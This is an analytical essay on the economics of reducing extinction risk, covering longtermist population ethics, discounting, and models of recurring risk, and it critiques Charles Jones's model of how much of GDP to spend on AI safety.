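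The $9,200 figure is probably too high, for the same reason that the mean cost in NunoSempere's simulation is. Lewis's project saves about 330,000 years of life per $1 billion, or one year for every $3,000.

Age makes far less difference than the assumed effect of spending. A commenter on Lewis's post supposed that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within 50 years and that a single payment of $1 billion would remove a hundredth of that risk. Saving a life would then cost $125, compared with about $130,000 on Lewis's assumptions. The size of the risk accounts for a factor of ten in this thousandfold difference, and paying once instead of every year for a century accounts for the other factor of a hundred.

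### Dying together

Adding up individual values treats the death of everyone at once as no worse than the same number of separate deaths. Many people would find this strange. If society has a special aversion to large disasters, the sum is too low.

The evidence for such an aversion is weak. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich reviewed studies of how people compare risks with the same average number of deaths, such as one certain death and a 1-in-1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths. They found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. However, their review covers social risks in general, and people's attitudes toward disasters with survivors may be a poor guide to their attitudes toward extinction.

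The manner of death could also justify a higher value. British and American agencies have recommended placing a higher value on preventing cancer deaths than accidental deaths, because dying of cancer tends to be more unpleasant. Shulman and Thornley suggest the same for deaths in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic. Whether this applies to AI is less clear, since nobody knows how an AI system would kill people.

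A survey they cite asked people whether extinction is uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills almost everyone. Only 23 per cent said it was. The figure rose to 50 per cent when the researchers prompted people to think about the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Much of what people find especially bad about extinction therefore seems to be the loss of future generations, which is left out when we count only the lives of people now alive.

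## Counting future people, discounting and later risks

Some dangers are too unlikely to justify much spending for the sake of people now alive but can justify a great deal once future generations are counted. Matheny (2007) showed this with asteroids in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, and later writers have borrowed many of his assumptions.

### Matheny's asteroid calculation

Matheny considers a system that could find and deflect dangerous asteroids. He puts its cost at $20 billion over a century and assumes it would halve the risk of extinction from an impact. That risk is about 1 in a million per century, so the system would lower it by 1 in 2 million.

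He then estimates how much life an impact would prevent. *Homo erectus*, a close relative of our species, lasted about 1.8 million years. If humans last as long, they have about 1.6 million years left. With a steady population of 10 billion, the human future contains

10 billion × 1.6 million = 1.6 × 10^16 years of life.

A 1-in-2-million chance of saving all of them is worth 8 billion years of life on average. At a cost of $20 billion, that is $2.50 per year of life, far below the American health threshold of $50,000.

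The length of the future drives this result. In the table, the price of the system and the asteroid risk stay the same.

| Future that counts | Cost per year of life saved |
| --- | --- |
| The years left to people now alive | At least $160,000 |
| 1,000 years | $4,000 |
| 1.6 million years | $2.50 |
| 1 billion years | $0.004 |

The top row uses Lewis's total of 247 billion years. The bottom row uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's point that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. Shortening the future to 1,000 years changes the result as much as a 1,600-fold error in Matheny's price for the system would.

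Newberry updated Matheny's estimate using past spending on detection alone. Under Matheny's assumptions about the future, even Newberry's cautious figures imply a cost of about $110 per year of life.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* counts 10^16 future years of life in assessing a $250 billion programme that lowers the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1 per cent. The programme costs between 12.5 cents and $1,600 per year of life, depending on which of three methods is used to estimate that risk. Spending the same sum on a 20 per cent cut in the risk of a disaster that kills 10,000 to 100,000 people would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million per year of life. But if we count only the 247 billion years of life left to people alive today, preventing extinction costs about 40,000 times as much, between $5,000 and $65 million per year of life, and no longer has a clear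 advantage.

### Possible people and people who will exist anyway

Matheny counts people who will never exist if humanity dies out. This follows from the total view in population ethics, which holds that every additional good life makes the world better, whenever someone lives it. On a person-affecting view, an event is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist can't be harmed.

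A person-affecting view can still give weight to future people. If a government buries nuclear waste carelessly, it may poison people in 2300 who were going to exist anyway. If humanity dies out in 2100, nobody will be alive in 2300 to be harmed, so only the people killed in the extinction count.

Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everyone. *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, which reports the survey on whether extinction is uniquely bad, describes the view that extinction is bad mainly because it kills everyone alive. On that view, the second war is only slightly worse, because it adds 82 million deaths to 8.1 billion. On the total view, the second war also destroys Matheny's 1.6 × 10^16 years of life, if the survivors of the first war would have recovered. That is about 60,000 times the years of life that the first war takes from its victims.

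Both views have implications that many people reject. The total view implies that a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one. The person-affecting view has difficulty explaining why it is wrong to dispose of nuclear waste carelessly. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so safe disposal might eventually produce an entirely different set of citizens. The people whom the careless policy poisons would then never have existed under the safe one, so it is hard to say whom the careless policy made worse off.

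If a funder who is unsure whether to count future lives gives them 1 per cent of the weight of present lives, Matheny's cost is still only about $250 per year of life, because he assumes such a large future. To avoid this result, a funder has to disregard possible lives almost completely or limit how many generations count. Shulman and Thornley keep the longtermist argument out of government policy because of the sacrifices it could require, and Charles Jones allows for one future generation in a version of his model.

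### Three reasons to discount

Discounting also limits how much distant generations count. The table shows its effect on the value of saving a life 500 years from now and the cost of Matheny's asteroid system.

| Discount rate | Lives in 500 years that equal one today | Present value of a $10 million life | Matheny's cost per year of life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | $10 million | $2.50 |
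| 1% | 145 | $69,000 | $40,000 |
| 5% | 39 billion | $0.00025 | $200,000 |

At a 5 per cent discount rate, the deaths of 10 billion people in 500 years matter about a quarter as much as one death today. The last column assumes the asteroid would strike immediately. A later impact would make the costs at 1 and 5 per cent even higher.

Economists discount for three reasons, and they don't all apply to saving lives. One is impatience, a preference for having good things sooner. People are entitled to be impatient about their own pleasures, but impatience seems a poor reason to care less about other people's deaths when they happen later. The usual defence of discounting for impatience is that without it, small effects on distant generations could outweigh almost everything that matters to people today.

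Growing wealth is a better reason to discount, but it applies to money rather than lives. If people in 2526 are much richer than we are, an extra $100 will do less for them. With γ at 1.5 and consumption growing by 2 per cent a year, this justifies discounting future dollars by 3 per cent a year. But a richer person's life isn't worth less, and richer people will pay more to protect their lives. In many economic models, the amount they will pay eventually grows by the same 3 per cent a year, which cancels the discount. A calculation that discounts for wealth but keeps the value of a life at $10 million therefore undervalues future lives.

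The risk of human extinction justifies some discounting even for someone who cares about all generations equally, because a benefit in 2526 is worth nothing if nobody is there to receive it. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) distinguishes this risk from the risk of individual death. People who die can leave their savings to their children, so someone who cares about the next generation still has a reason to save, but extinction would leave nobody to inherit the money.

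The *Stern Review*, a British government report on climate change, put the risk of extinction at 0.1 per cent a year. At that rate, a life 500 years away keeps about 61 per cent of its value. But as *Extinction risk and longtermism* calculates, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is less than 1 in 22,000, so nearly all of Matheny's 1.6 million years count for almost nothing.

### When every century is equally dangerous

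Later risks therefore matter to the value of preventing extinction now. In a simple model by Toby Ord, each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and the same extinction risk, r. The expected value of the future is

v × (1 − r) + v × (1 − r)² + v × (1 − r)³ + … = v × (1 − r) ÷ r.

If r is 20 per cent, the future is worth four centuries. If r is 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999.

Suppose a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk and doesn't affect later risks. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v × (1 − r) ÷ r for all the later ones, which adds up to v ÷ r. The project is therefore worth

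f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v.

The value of halving the risk, r, does not depend on how large r is. If r is 20 per cent, halving it raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points and survival is worth five centuries, so the project is worth half a century. If r is 2 per cent, halving it adds only 1 point, but survival is worth 50 centuries, so the project is still worth half a century.

Thorstad uses this result in *High risk, low reward* to challenge people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. High risk shortens the expected future, so there is less to save. If a project removes one percentage point of risk instead of a fixed fraction, its value falls as risk rises. The reduction is worth half a century when r is 2 per cent but only a twentieth of a century when r is 20 per cent.

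This model changes Matheny's result a great deal. If the total risk from all causes is 10 per cent in every century, surviving this century is worth 10 centuries instead of 16,000, and the asteroid system costs $4,000 per year of life.

Thorstad grants several assumptions that favour his opponents. If the next century is worth twice as much as this one, the one after that three times as much, and so on, removing a tenth of a 20 per cent risk is worth only half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the same reduction is worth about 4.5 centuries. Projects with lasting effects are worth more, and Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to cover different lengths of protection. But even a project that lowered a 20 per cent risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

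These values are small only compared with the astronomical ones. A century with 10 billion people contains a trillion years of life, so removing 1 per cent of this century's risk is worth 10 billion years of life. If that costs $1 billion, each year of life costs 10 cents. Thorstad's argument rules out the claim that tiny reductions in risk outweigh every other good cause, but the case is still strong for any project that removes a substantial share of the risk at a moderate price.

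### Halving all human-made risk

In *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*, Tseng, Chen and Hwang estimate the benefit of halving all extinction risks that people wholly or partly cause, including nuclear war, climate change and AI. They assume a constant yearly chance of extinction, halve it from 2026 to 2125, and then return it to its original level. To choose a plausible range, they convert published guesses about extinction into yearly rates, which run from about 0.07 to 1.5 per cent.

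On these assumptions, halving the risk adds 35 to 49 years to humanity's expected survival. For a steady population of 8.4 billion, that is 296 to 412 billion years of life.

The f × v formula predicts a gain of about 50 years, since f is a half and v is 100 years. The gain is smaller at the top of the range because halving a yearly risk of 1.5 per cent lowers the risk for the century from 77 to only 52 per cent. Tseng, Chen and Hwang were surprised that the gain hardly changed when they varied the limit on humanity's lifespan from 10,000 to 1.6 million years. The formula explains this result too. At the risks they consider most plausible, humanity has almost no chance of reaching those distant years, so counting them makes little difference.

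The monetary results are less reliable. Tseng, Chen and Hwang value each year of life at world output per person, about $13,138, but they give two different ranges for the total benefit, $1,315 to $1,831 trillion and $3,582 to $4,988 trillion. Their inputs imply about $3,900 to $5,400 trillion, which is closer to the higher range.

They also couldn't test ordinary rates of growth or discounting. Over 1.6 million years, population growth above 0.1 per cent a year made the benefits infinite, as did income growth above 0.01 per cent. Discount rates above 0.0001 per cent made some of the benefits negative. Discounting can't turn a benefit into a loss, so the method must have a fault. The likely cause is a step that rescales the probabilities so that humanity always dies out within 1.6 million years. Without that step, a discount rate of 1 per cent would reduce the 49-year gain to about 2 years.

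The study doesn't estimate what halving the risk would cost, though Tseng, Chen and Hwang suggest adding the effectiveness of spending in future work.

### If the danger passes

Matheny gets a much larger benefit partly because he assumes that if humanity avoids preventable disasters this century, it will go on to survive for 1.6 million years. Many people who are pessimistic about the present are similarly optimistic about later centuries. They believe we live in a "time of perils", in which new technology has made us dangerous to ourselves before we have learned to control it.

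Suppose the high risk, r, lasts for N centuries including this one and then falls to a lower level, l. A project that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. To reach safety, people must also survive the other N − 1 dangerous centuries, so the chance of reaching it rises by

f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1).

If f is 10 per cent, r is 20 per cent and N is 2, the chance of reaching safety rises by 1.6 percentage points. With a later risk of 0.1 per cent per century, safety is worth about 1,000 centuries, so the project is worth about 16 centuries. Thorstad writes 160, but his formula gives 16. The table shows his results for other cases, in centuries.

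| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The project is very valuable only if the period of danger is short and the later risk is tiny. If only natural dangers were left, the risk might be about 0.01 per cent per century. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to estimate that the natural risk is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year.

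Thorstad doubts that human-made risk will fall that far. Future technology will probably be more powerful than ours, so there is reason to expect more danger. He finds some of his opponents' accounts of how humanity will become wiser too vague. Greater unity between countries, for example, would encourage governments to consider everyone's safety. But several countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's population, so uniting them with the rest would multiply the number of people each government cares about by at most 20. He thinks risk would have to fall by orders of magnitude more than that.

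He sets aside the important possibility that advanced AI could end the danger by managing all the other risks. *Extinction risk and longtermism* relies partly on this possibility in its reply to him. It also argues that a constant risk is the wrong model for AI. The chance of nuclear war accumulates for as long as countries have the weapons, but creating superintelligence might be a single dangerous transition. If people survive it, or if superintelligence turns out to be impossible, that danger is over.

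Another part of the reply is that nobody knows the long-run risk, and this uncertainty makes a long future more likely than it would be if the risk were known to equal its average. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.01 per cent. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is almost zero at the higher rate and 37 per cent at the lower one, so it is about 18 per cent overall. A constant risk of 0.017 per cent a year would give the same chance. At the average of the two rates, 0.055 per cent, the chance would be only about 0.4 per cent.

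Thorstad accepts that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the time of perils can make reducing risk astronomically valuable. The safe future has to be immense for this to hold. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill put the expected number of future lives at 10^24. If a safe future contained that many, at 10 billion lives per century, a one-in-a-million chance of it would make the project above worth about 1.6 million centuries. If humanity instead stayed on Earth for a billion years with a steady population, the same chance would add only 0.16 of a century. A funder who relies on such calculations bases the budget on a possibility that is almost certainly false. *Extinction risk and longtermism* avoids this by giving long-term survival a 5 or 10 per cent chance, but that figure is its author's subjective judgment.

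In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, Grilo (2024) questions whether preventing an early extinction makes a very long future more likely. He expects it mostly to lead to slightly better outcomes, such as humanity dying out a little later. In a comment, Owen Cotton-Barratt replies that preventing a person's death in even a short period greatly increases their life expectancy, unless it only postpones the death by moments. Another commenter gives the example of a healthy 22-year-old stranded on an island, whose only hope is a dangerous week on a life raft. If she survives the week, she can expect to live for decades. Grilo's argument is strong if humanity would still be vulnerable after surviving one threat and would soon face another.

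### Is extinction uniquely permanent?

The longtermist case for prioritizing extinction risk over other disasters depends on the assumption that humanity would recover from any lesser disaster. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) accept the total view and test this assumption with standard population models.

The argument starts by assuming that governments care only about people now alive and divide their budgets so that the last dollar does equal good against every danger. Suppose another $1 million would save 100 lives on average, whichever danger it is spent on. It would then lower the probability of extinction, which would kill 8 billion people, by 1 in 80 million, or the probability of a war that would kill 4 billion by 1 in 40 million.

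A longtermist counts the future lives that each disaster would prevent. If the war would permanently halve the population, a 1-in-40-million cut in its probability saves as many future lives, in expectation, as a 1-in-80-million cut in extinction risk. If the population would recover within a few centuries, the money does far more good when spent on reducing extinction risk. Alexandrie and Eden summarise this by dividing the percentage of lives lost in the long run by the percentage lost in the short run. For extinction, the ratio is 1 (100 ÷ 100). For the war, it is also 1 (50 ÷ 50) if the population never recovers, but close to zero if it recovers quickly.

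The ratio depends on why people have children. In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. Survivors of a disaster have more land each, so they have larger families until the population returns to its old size. If social norms determine family size instead, the survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway, and the loss is permanent.

In the Barro-Becker model, which economists commonly use for modern fertility, survivors of a disaster are richer and can afford more children, but scarce labour also raises wages, so they lose more income when they spend time raising children. In Alexandrie and Eden's version, the population partly recovers from disasters that kill less than 13 per cent of people, while larger disasters reduce it by more in the long run than at first. The long-run loss is greatest relative to the initial loss when a disaster kills about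 35 per cent. Alexandrie and Eden warn against relying on the exact figures.

If a disaster destroys people and capital in equal proportion, wages and wealth per person stay the same. In economic models where capital can replace natural resources, survivors then have no reason to change the size of their families, so the loss is permanent. By the same reasoning, saving a life and adding one person's share of capital permanently enlarges the population. Alexandrie and Eden estimate the cost at $45,000, with $5,000 to save a life with malaria nets and $40,000 for capital. If there are 10^24 future lives, each $100 spent this way would add about 275 billion lives. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $100 would add 200 million lives if spent on biosecurity and 300,000 if spent on asteroid detection.

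Alexandrie and Eden don't claim that this estimate is reliable, and its assumptions are hard to reconcile. Even a billion years on Earth at 10 billion lives per century would produce only 10^17 lives, so a future with 10^24 must involve settling space or radically different kinds of life. Resources might limit the population of such a future, in which case an extra family today would hardly affect its final size. Still, the malaria programme would match biosecurity if its effect persisted through less than 0.1 per cent of those future lives.

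The assumption that governments already divide their money sensibly is also doubtful. If they spend less on preventing extinction than even their own citizens' interests justify, the cheapest ways to prevent it are still available, and a dollar can do more than the ratio implies. But the population models show that a longtermist can't assume that every smaller disaster is temporary.

### If the future is bad

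These calculations also assume that future lives will be good on balance. Suppose survival leads to a good future with 90 per cent probability and a bad one with 10 per cent, and that both contain the same number of lives. If a year in the bad future is as bad as a year in the good one is good, the average year is worth 0.8 of a good one, and Matheny's cost rises from $2.50 to about $3.10. If a year in the bad future is nine times as bad, the average is zero. If it is worse than that, preventing extinction does harm on the total view.

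A comment on Grilo's essay describes how this could happen. Preventing extinction makes an empty future less likely, so a future better than an empty one and a future worse than an empty one both become more likely. Someone who wants to prevent extinction for the sake of future generations then has to explain why the better futures matter more.

The answer also depends on whose lives count. Grilo leaves wild animals out of his sketch because he doesn't know whether their lives are good or bad. He also thinks that if advanced AI caused human extinction, suitable successors would very probably remain, either AI systems or some combination of AI and humans. On that view, much of the future's value could survive without humans. Tseng, Chen and Hwang give successor species no weight, so in their model human extinction ends everything of value.

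How a project prevents extinction matters to a funder who takes bad futures seriously. A treaty that stops one engineered pandemic does little to change how good later centuries would be. But a method that makes AI systems follow human instructions could prevent extinction and also help a dictator stay in power for centuries. A funder who counts only people now alive has less reason to worry about bad futures, since most of those people presumably want to go on living.

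## A full calculation for AI: Jones's model of optimal spending

Charles Jones's main calculation gives the optimal budget for AI safety as a share of GDP. It counts only people now alive, so it avoids the disputes about distant generations and bad futures. The March 2025 version of his paper sets out the full model.

### From Covid-19 to a first estimate

Jones starts with Covid-19, which killed about 1.3 million Americans. He estimates that the mortality risk was around 0.3 per cent and that the country lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP as people stayed at home and businesses closed. He argues that if AI poses at least as great a mortality risk, a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

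The comparison is loose because the 0.3 per cent is the share of people who died despite the precautions, but the value of the precautions depends on how many more would have died without them. The pandemic was also short, while Jones considers paying for AI safety every year for a decade. If 4 per cent of one year's GDP is the right sacrifice for a 0.3 per cent risk, the same ratio gives about 13 per cent of one year's GDP for a 1 per cent risk, or 1.3 per cent a year over ten years.

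Jones accepts that nobody showed the 4 per cent was optimal. In a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), he called it conservative if anything. In an earlier paper, he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow found that Americans would have given up 28 per cent of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming it killed 0.44 per cent of them.

His other starting point is the $10 million value of a statistical life. At that value, an American would pay $100,000 to eliminate a 1 per cent risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $86,000). Spread over two decades, that payment is roughly 5 per cent of GDP a year. This is the amount people would pay to remove the whole risk, so Jones needs a model of how much spending reduces it.

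In the model, a person divides income y between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of the period, which might last ten years, everyone dies with probability δ(x). This probability falls as x rises. Those who survive enjoy the rest of their lives, which have a value of V. The person chooses x to make

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

as large as possible, where u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming c and β discounts the future. One more dollar for safety costs u′(c), the satisfaction from the last dollar of consumption, and raises the chance of survival by −δ′(x). At the best budget, the two sides balance:

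u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V.

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c gives

x ÷ c = [−δ′(x) × x ÷ δ(x)] × δ(x) × [β × V ÷ (u′(c) × c)].

The first bracket is the elasticity of risk to spending. The last is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. If s is the share of income that goes on safety, x ÷ c is the same as s ÷ (1 − s), so

s ÷ (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life.

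For a first estimate, Jones takes an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent. Average consumption is about $56,000, so a $10 million life is worth around 180 years of it. The result is

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

In his January 2025 draft, Jones wrote that spending at least this share of GDP was "likely optimal". By March, he had softened this to "could be optimal".

The 1.8 per cent is a share of consumption. Jones's model has no investment or government, so consumption and GDP are the same, but actual GDP is about 1.5 times consumption. As a share of actual GDP, the estimate is about 1.2 per cent.

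The elasticity is the weakest input, because Jones says only that 0.01 seems plausible. That estimate also has to hold at the optimal budget, when researchers have already done the easier work, not just at today's much smaller budget.

### The risk curve

For the full calculation, Jones replaces the single elasticity with a curve:

δ(x) = (1 − m) × δ0 + m × δ0 × e^(−αNx).

Here δ0 is the risk if nobody spends anything, and m is the mitigable share, the fraction of that risk that unlimited spending could remove. Jones writes m as φ, but it is unrelated to the knowledge exponent in the research production function. N people each spend x, and α determines how effective their spending is.

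To choose α, Jones asks what share of the mitigable risk a full year's GDP would remove. He calls this share ξ and sets it at one half. Each further year's GDP then removes half of whatever is left. With half of a 1 per cent risk mitigable, total spending of G years' GDP leaves a risk of

0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^G.

Spending one year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75 per cent, and spending a second year's GDP lowers it to about 0.63 per cent. No budget can bring it below 0.5 per cent.

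| Input | Baseline | Range in Jones's simulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk without spending (δ0) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Mitigable share (m) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of mitigable risk removed by a year's GDP (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives (T) | 10 | 5–20 |
| Yearly discount factor | 0.99 | Fixed |
| Dislike of losing consumption (γ) | 2 | Fixed |
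| Value placed on future generations | None | None |

The parameter γ is the same as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, and a value of 2 limits how much consumption people will give up. Jones also reduces the value of a life to account for the delay before the danger arrives. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left by then, so the value falls from 180 years of consumption to 180 × 30 ÷ 40 × 0.99^10, or about 122.

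Since people spend a share s of GDP every year for T years, αN equals −T × ln(1 − ξ), which is 6.93 in the baseline. The best budget then satisfies

e^(6.93s) = 6.93 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122 × (1 − s)².

The left side rises with s and the right side falls. They meet at about 3, where s is 0.158.

### What the model recommends

In the baseline case, optimal spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, which removes two-thirds of the mitigable risk. Jones then changes one input at a time.

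| Change from the baseline | Best yearly budget, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Mitigable share of 20% | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the mitigable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the mitigable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
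| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending can lower the best budget, as in the 80 per cent case, because removing most of the mitigable risk then takes less money. In the last row, Jones adds a future generation as large as the present one and values each newborn life at twice that of a 40-year-old, which triples the value at stake.

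Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from the ranges above. He repeated them with one future generation included, and again with risks of up to 10 per cent.

| Result | Only people now alive | One future generation | Risk of 0–10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the best budgets | 8.1% of GDP | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Simulations where the best budget is at least 1% | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |
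| Simulations where it is zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |

The 8.1 per cent average combines two very different sets of results. In the first column, fewer than 2 per cent of the simulations give an optimal budget above zero but below 1 per cent of GDP. In almost all the others, the optimal budget is either zero or hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

### When the best budget is zero

On Jones's curve, each dollar achieves less than the one before, so if the first dollar isn't worth spending, no later dollar is either. With no spending, e^(−αNx) is 1 and consumption equals income. The condition for spending nothing is therefore

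αN × m × δ0 × (value of life) < 1.

The last three terms multiply to willingness to pay for removing the whole mitigable risk, in years of GDP. When ξ is small, αN is roughly ξ × T, so Jones simplifies the condition to

ξ × T × willingness to pay < 1.

In the baseline, willingness to pay is 0.5 × 1% × 122, or about 0.6 years of GDP. The left side of the condition is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, or about 4.2 without the approximation, so people should spend. They should spend nothing if the initial risk is below about 0.24 per cent, or if a year's GDP would remove less than about 15 per cent of the mitigable risk. The best budget is still 7.2 per cent of GDP when a year's GDP would remove 20 per cent of that risk, so it drops abruptly to zero as the share falls from 20 to 15 per cent.

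### Ten years of costs

Jones's equation appears to weigh the benefit of ten years' spending against the cost of only one. It calculates the fall in risk as if people spent 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade, a total of 1.58 years' GDP. But it measures the value of life in units of one year's consumption, and compares that value with the consumption given up in a single year.

The recommended budget costs more than people in the baseline would pay for the risk it removes. They would give up at most about 0.6 years of GDP to remove all of the mitigable risk. Removing two-thirds of it is worth about 0.4 years of GDP to them, but the budget costs 1.58 years. The budget's total can't be just 15.8 per cent of one year's GDP, because on Jones's own curve that would remove only about a tenth of the mitigable risk.

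Counting the cost in all ten years has the same effect on the answer as dividing the risk by ten.

| Initial risk | Best yearly budget, Jones's equation | Best yearly budget, all ten years' costs counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

When all the costs are counted, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys only about 42 cents of benefit. Spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent. Counting one future generation in the baseline gives a budget of 2.7 per cent of GDP instead of 29.5 per cent.

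A rough recalculation also raises the share of simulations in which the best budget is zero, from 33.1 per cent to about 85 per cent. If the risk can be as high as 10 per cent, the share rises from 12.8 per cent to about 50 per cent.

The first estimate has the same fault, since Jones defines its elasticity for spending that continues throughout the period. The 1.8 per cent should be the total for the period, or 0.18 per cent a year over ten years.

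Jones still uses the original results. His August 2025 slides repeat the equation, and Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, reports the average of just over 8 per cent. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), still concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios.

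That conclusion follows from a 5 per cent risk if Jones is right about the effect of spending, but not from a 1 per cent risk. This makes the probability of extinction much more important than his paper suggests. Five per cent is the lower of the two median answers in the survey of AI researchers, although the question they were asked also covered permanent disempowerment.

### What a year's GDP could achieve

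No measurement supports the assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the mitigable risk. American GDP is about $31 trillion, more than 10,000 times what AI safety philanthropists are likely to commit in 2026. In his San Francisco talk, Jones called it "a tricky question" how much another billion dollars would lower the risk. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprinted *New York Times* article, notes that he doesn't suggest how anyone might spend so much.

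The simulations treat every value of ξ from 0 to 99 per cent as equally likely, so a year's GDP removes less than 10 per cent of the mitigable risk in only about a tenth of them. Someone who doesn't know the effect even roughly could instead give equal weight to each tenfold range, as Cotton-Barratt does for the cost of solving a problem. If ξ is spread this way between 0.01 and 100 per cent and the other inputs stay at their baseline values, it falls below the 15 per cent threshold in about four-fifths of cases. The best budget in those cases would be zero, even with Jones's original equation.

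The assumption may still be too pessimistic about small budgets. On Jones's curve, the first $1 billion lowers the risk of extinction by only about 1 in 9 million, and lowering it by 0.01 percentage points costs almost $900 billion, about 700 times the top of NunoSempere's range for the AI safety field. NunoSempere's figures are mostly guesses too, but a funder who knows of a few promising projects has good reason to think that the first billion could lower the risk by more than Jones's curve implies.

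Logarithmic returns would make the early money much more productive. Suppose spending starts to help at $100 million, each tenfold increase removes the same amount of risk, and spending a year's GDP still removes half of the mitigable risk. Each tenfold increase then removes about 9 per cent of the mitigable risk. With ten years of costs counted, the best budget is 0.24 per cent of GDP a year, or about $75 billion, which would remove about 35 per cent of the mitigable risk.

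The table compares the two curves for different assumptions about effectiveness, keeping the risk at 1 per cent.

| Share of mitigable risk removed by a year's GDP | Jones's curve and equation | Jones's curve, all costs counted | Logarithmic curve, all costs counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 15.8% of GDP a year | 0 | 0.24% |
| 20% | 7.2% | 0 | 0.10% |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.02% |

In the first row, spending a year's GDP has the same effect under both curves, but the best budgets are very different. Jones's original equation would also give a much smaller budget under logarithmic returns, 2.3 per cent of GDP instead of 15.8. The best budget depends on what the next few billion dollars can do, and we can infer very little about that from an assumption about the effect of spending $31 trillion.

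The logarithmic budget also shrinks in proportion to effectiveness instead of suddenly dropping to zero. Even in the last row, it is about $7.5 billion a year, several times what philanthropists are likely to commit to AI safety in 2026.

Neither curve allows for a programme that achieves little until it is large. Jones's curve is steepest at zero, so it rules out increasing returns to additional spending. Suppose instead that spending G years' GDP leaves 0.5^(G²) of the mitigable risk. Spending one year's GDP still removes half of that risk, but Jones's test would reject all spending because the first dollar achieves nothing. Yet with this curve in his original model, the best budget would be about 18 per cent of GDP a year. If all ten years' costs were counted, it would be best to spend nothing.

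In talks, Jones makes the more modest claim that it would be easy to justify spending $100 billion a year, about a third of 1 per cent of GDP, compared with perhaps $1 billion now. The $100 billion figure is easier to defend than his paper's main results because it is close to the $75 billion from the logarithmic curve. In his February 2026 slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he acknowledges that the simple calculation from the value of life is "incomplete" because it ignores how well the spending works.

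### Lashkari's objections

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, responded to the paper in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (the slides are dated 2023, apparently by mistake). He calls the paper "admirably bold" and agrees that a lack of data is no reason to abandon an important problem. But he marks the elasticity of 0.01 with two question marks and questions most of the other inputs.

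Lashkari finds the comparison with Covid-19 thought-provoking but doubts that it applies to AI. The virus was clearly killing people, and the costs of limiting its spread were well defined. The danger from AI is more speculative, and it is less clear what the spending would achieve. He suggests climate change as another parallel, with more predictable probabilities and more concrete disasters, yet he puts American spending on mitigation and prevention at only about 0.6 to 1.2 per cent, presumably of GDP. Jones's baseline budget for AI safety is at least 13 times as large.

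Jones can reply that his model doesn't rely on the pandemic, because it uses the value of a statistical life. What a country spends on climate change is also weak evidence of what it should spend. In a January 2026 essay with the same title as his slides, Jones argues that damage to one weak link can do great harm. For example, someone could use an AI system with superhuman programming skills to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. These examples make the danger from AI less abstract, but they don't show how likely such misuse is to kill everyone.

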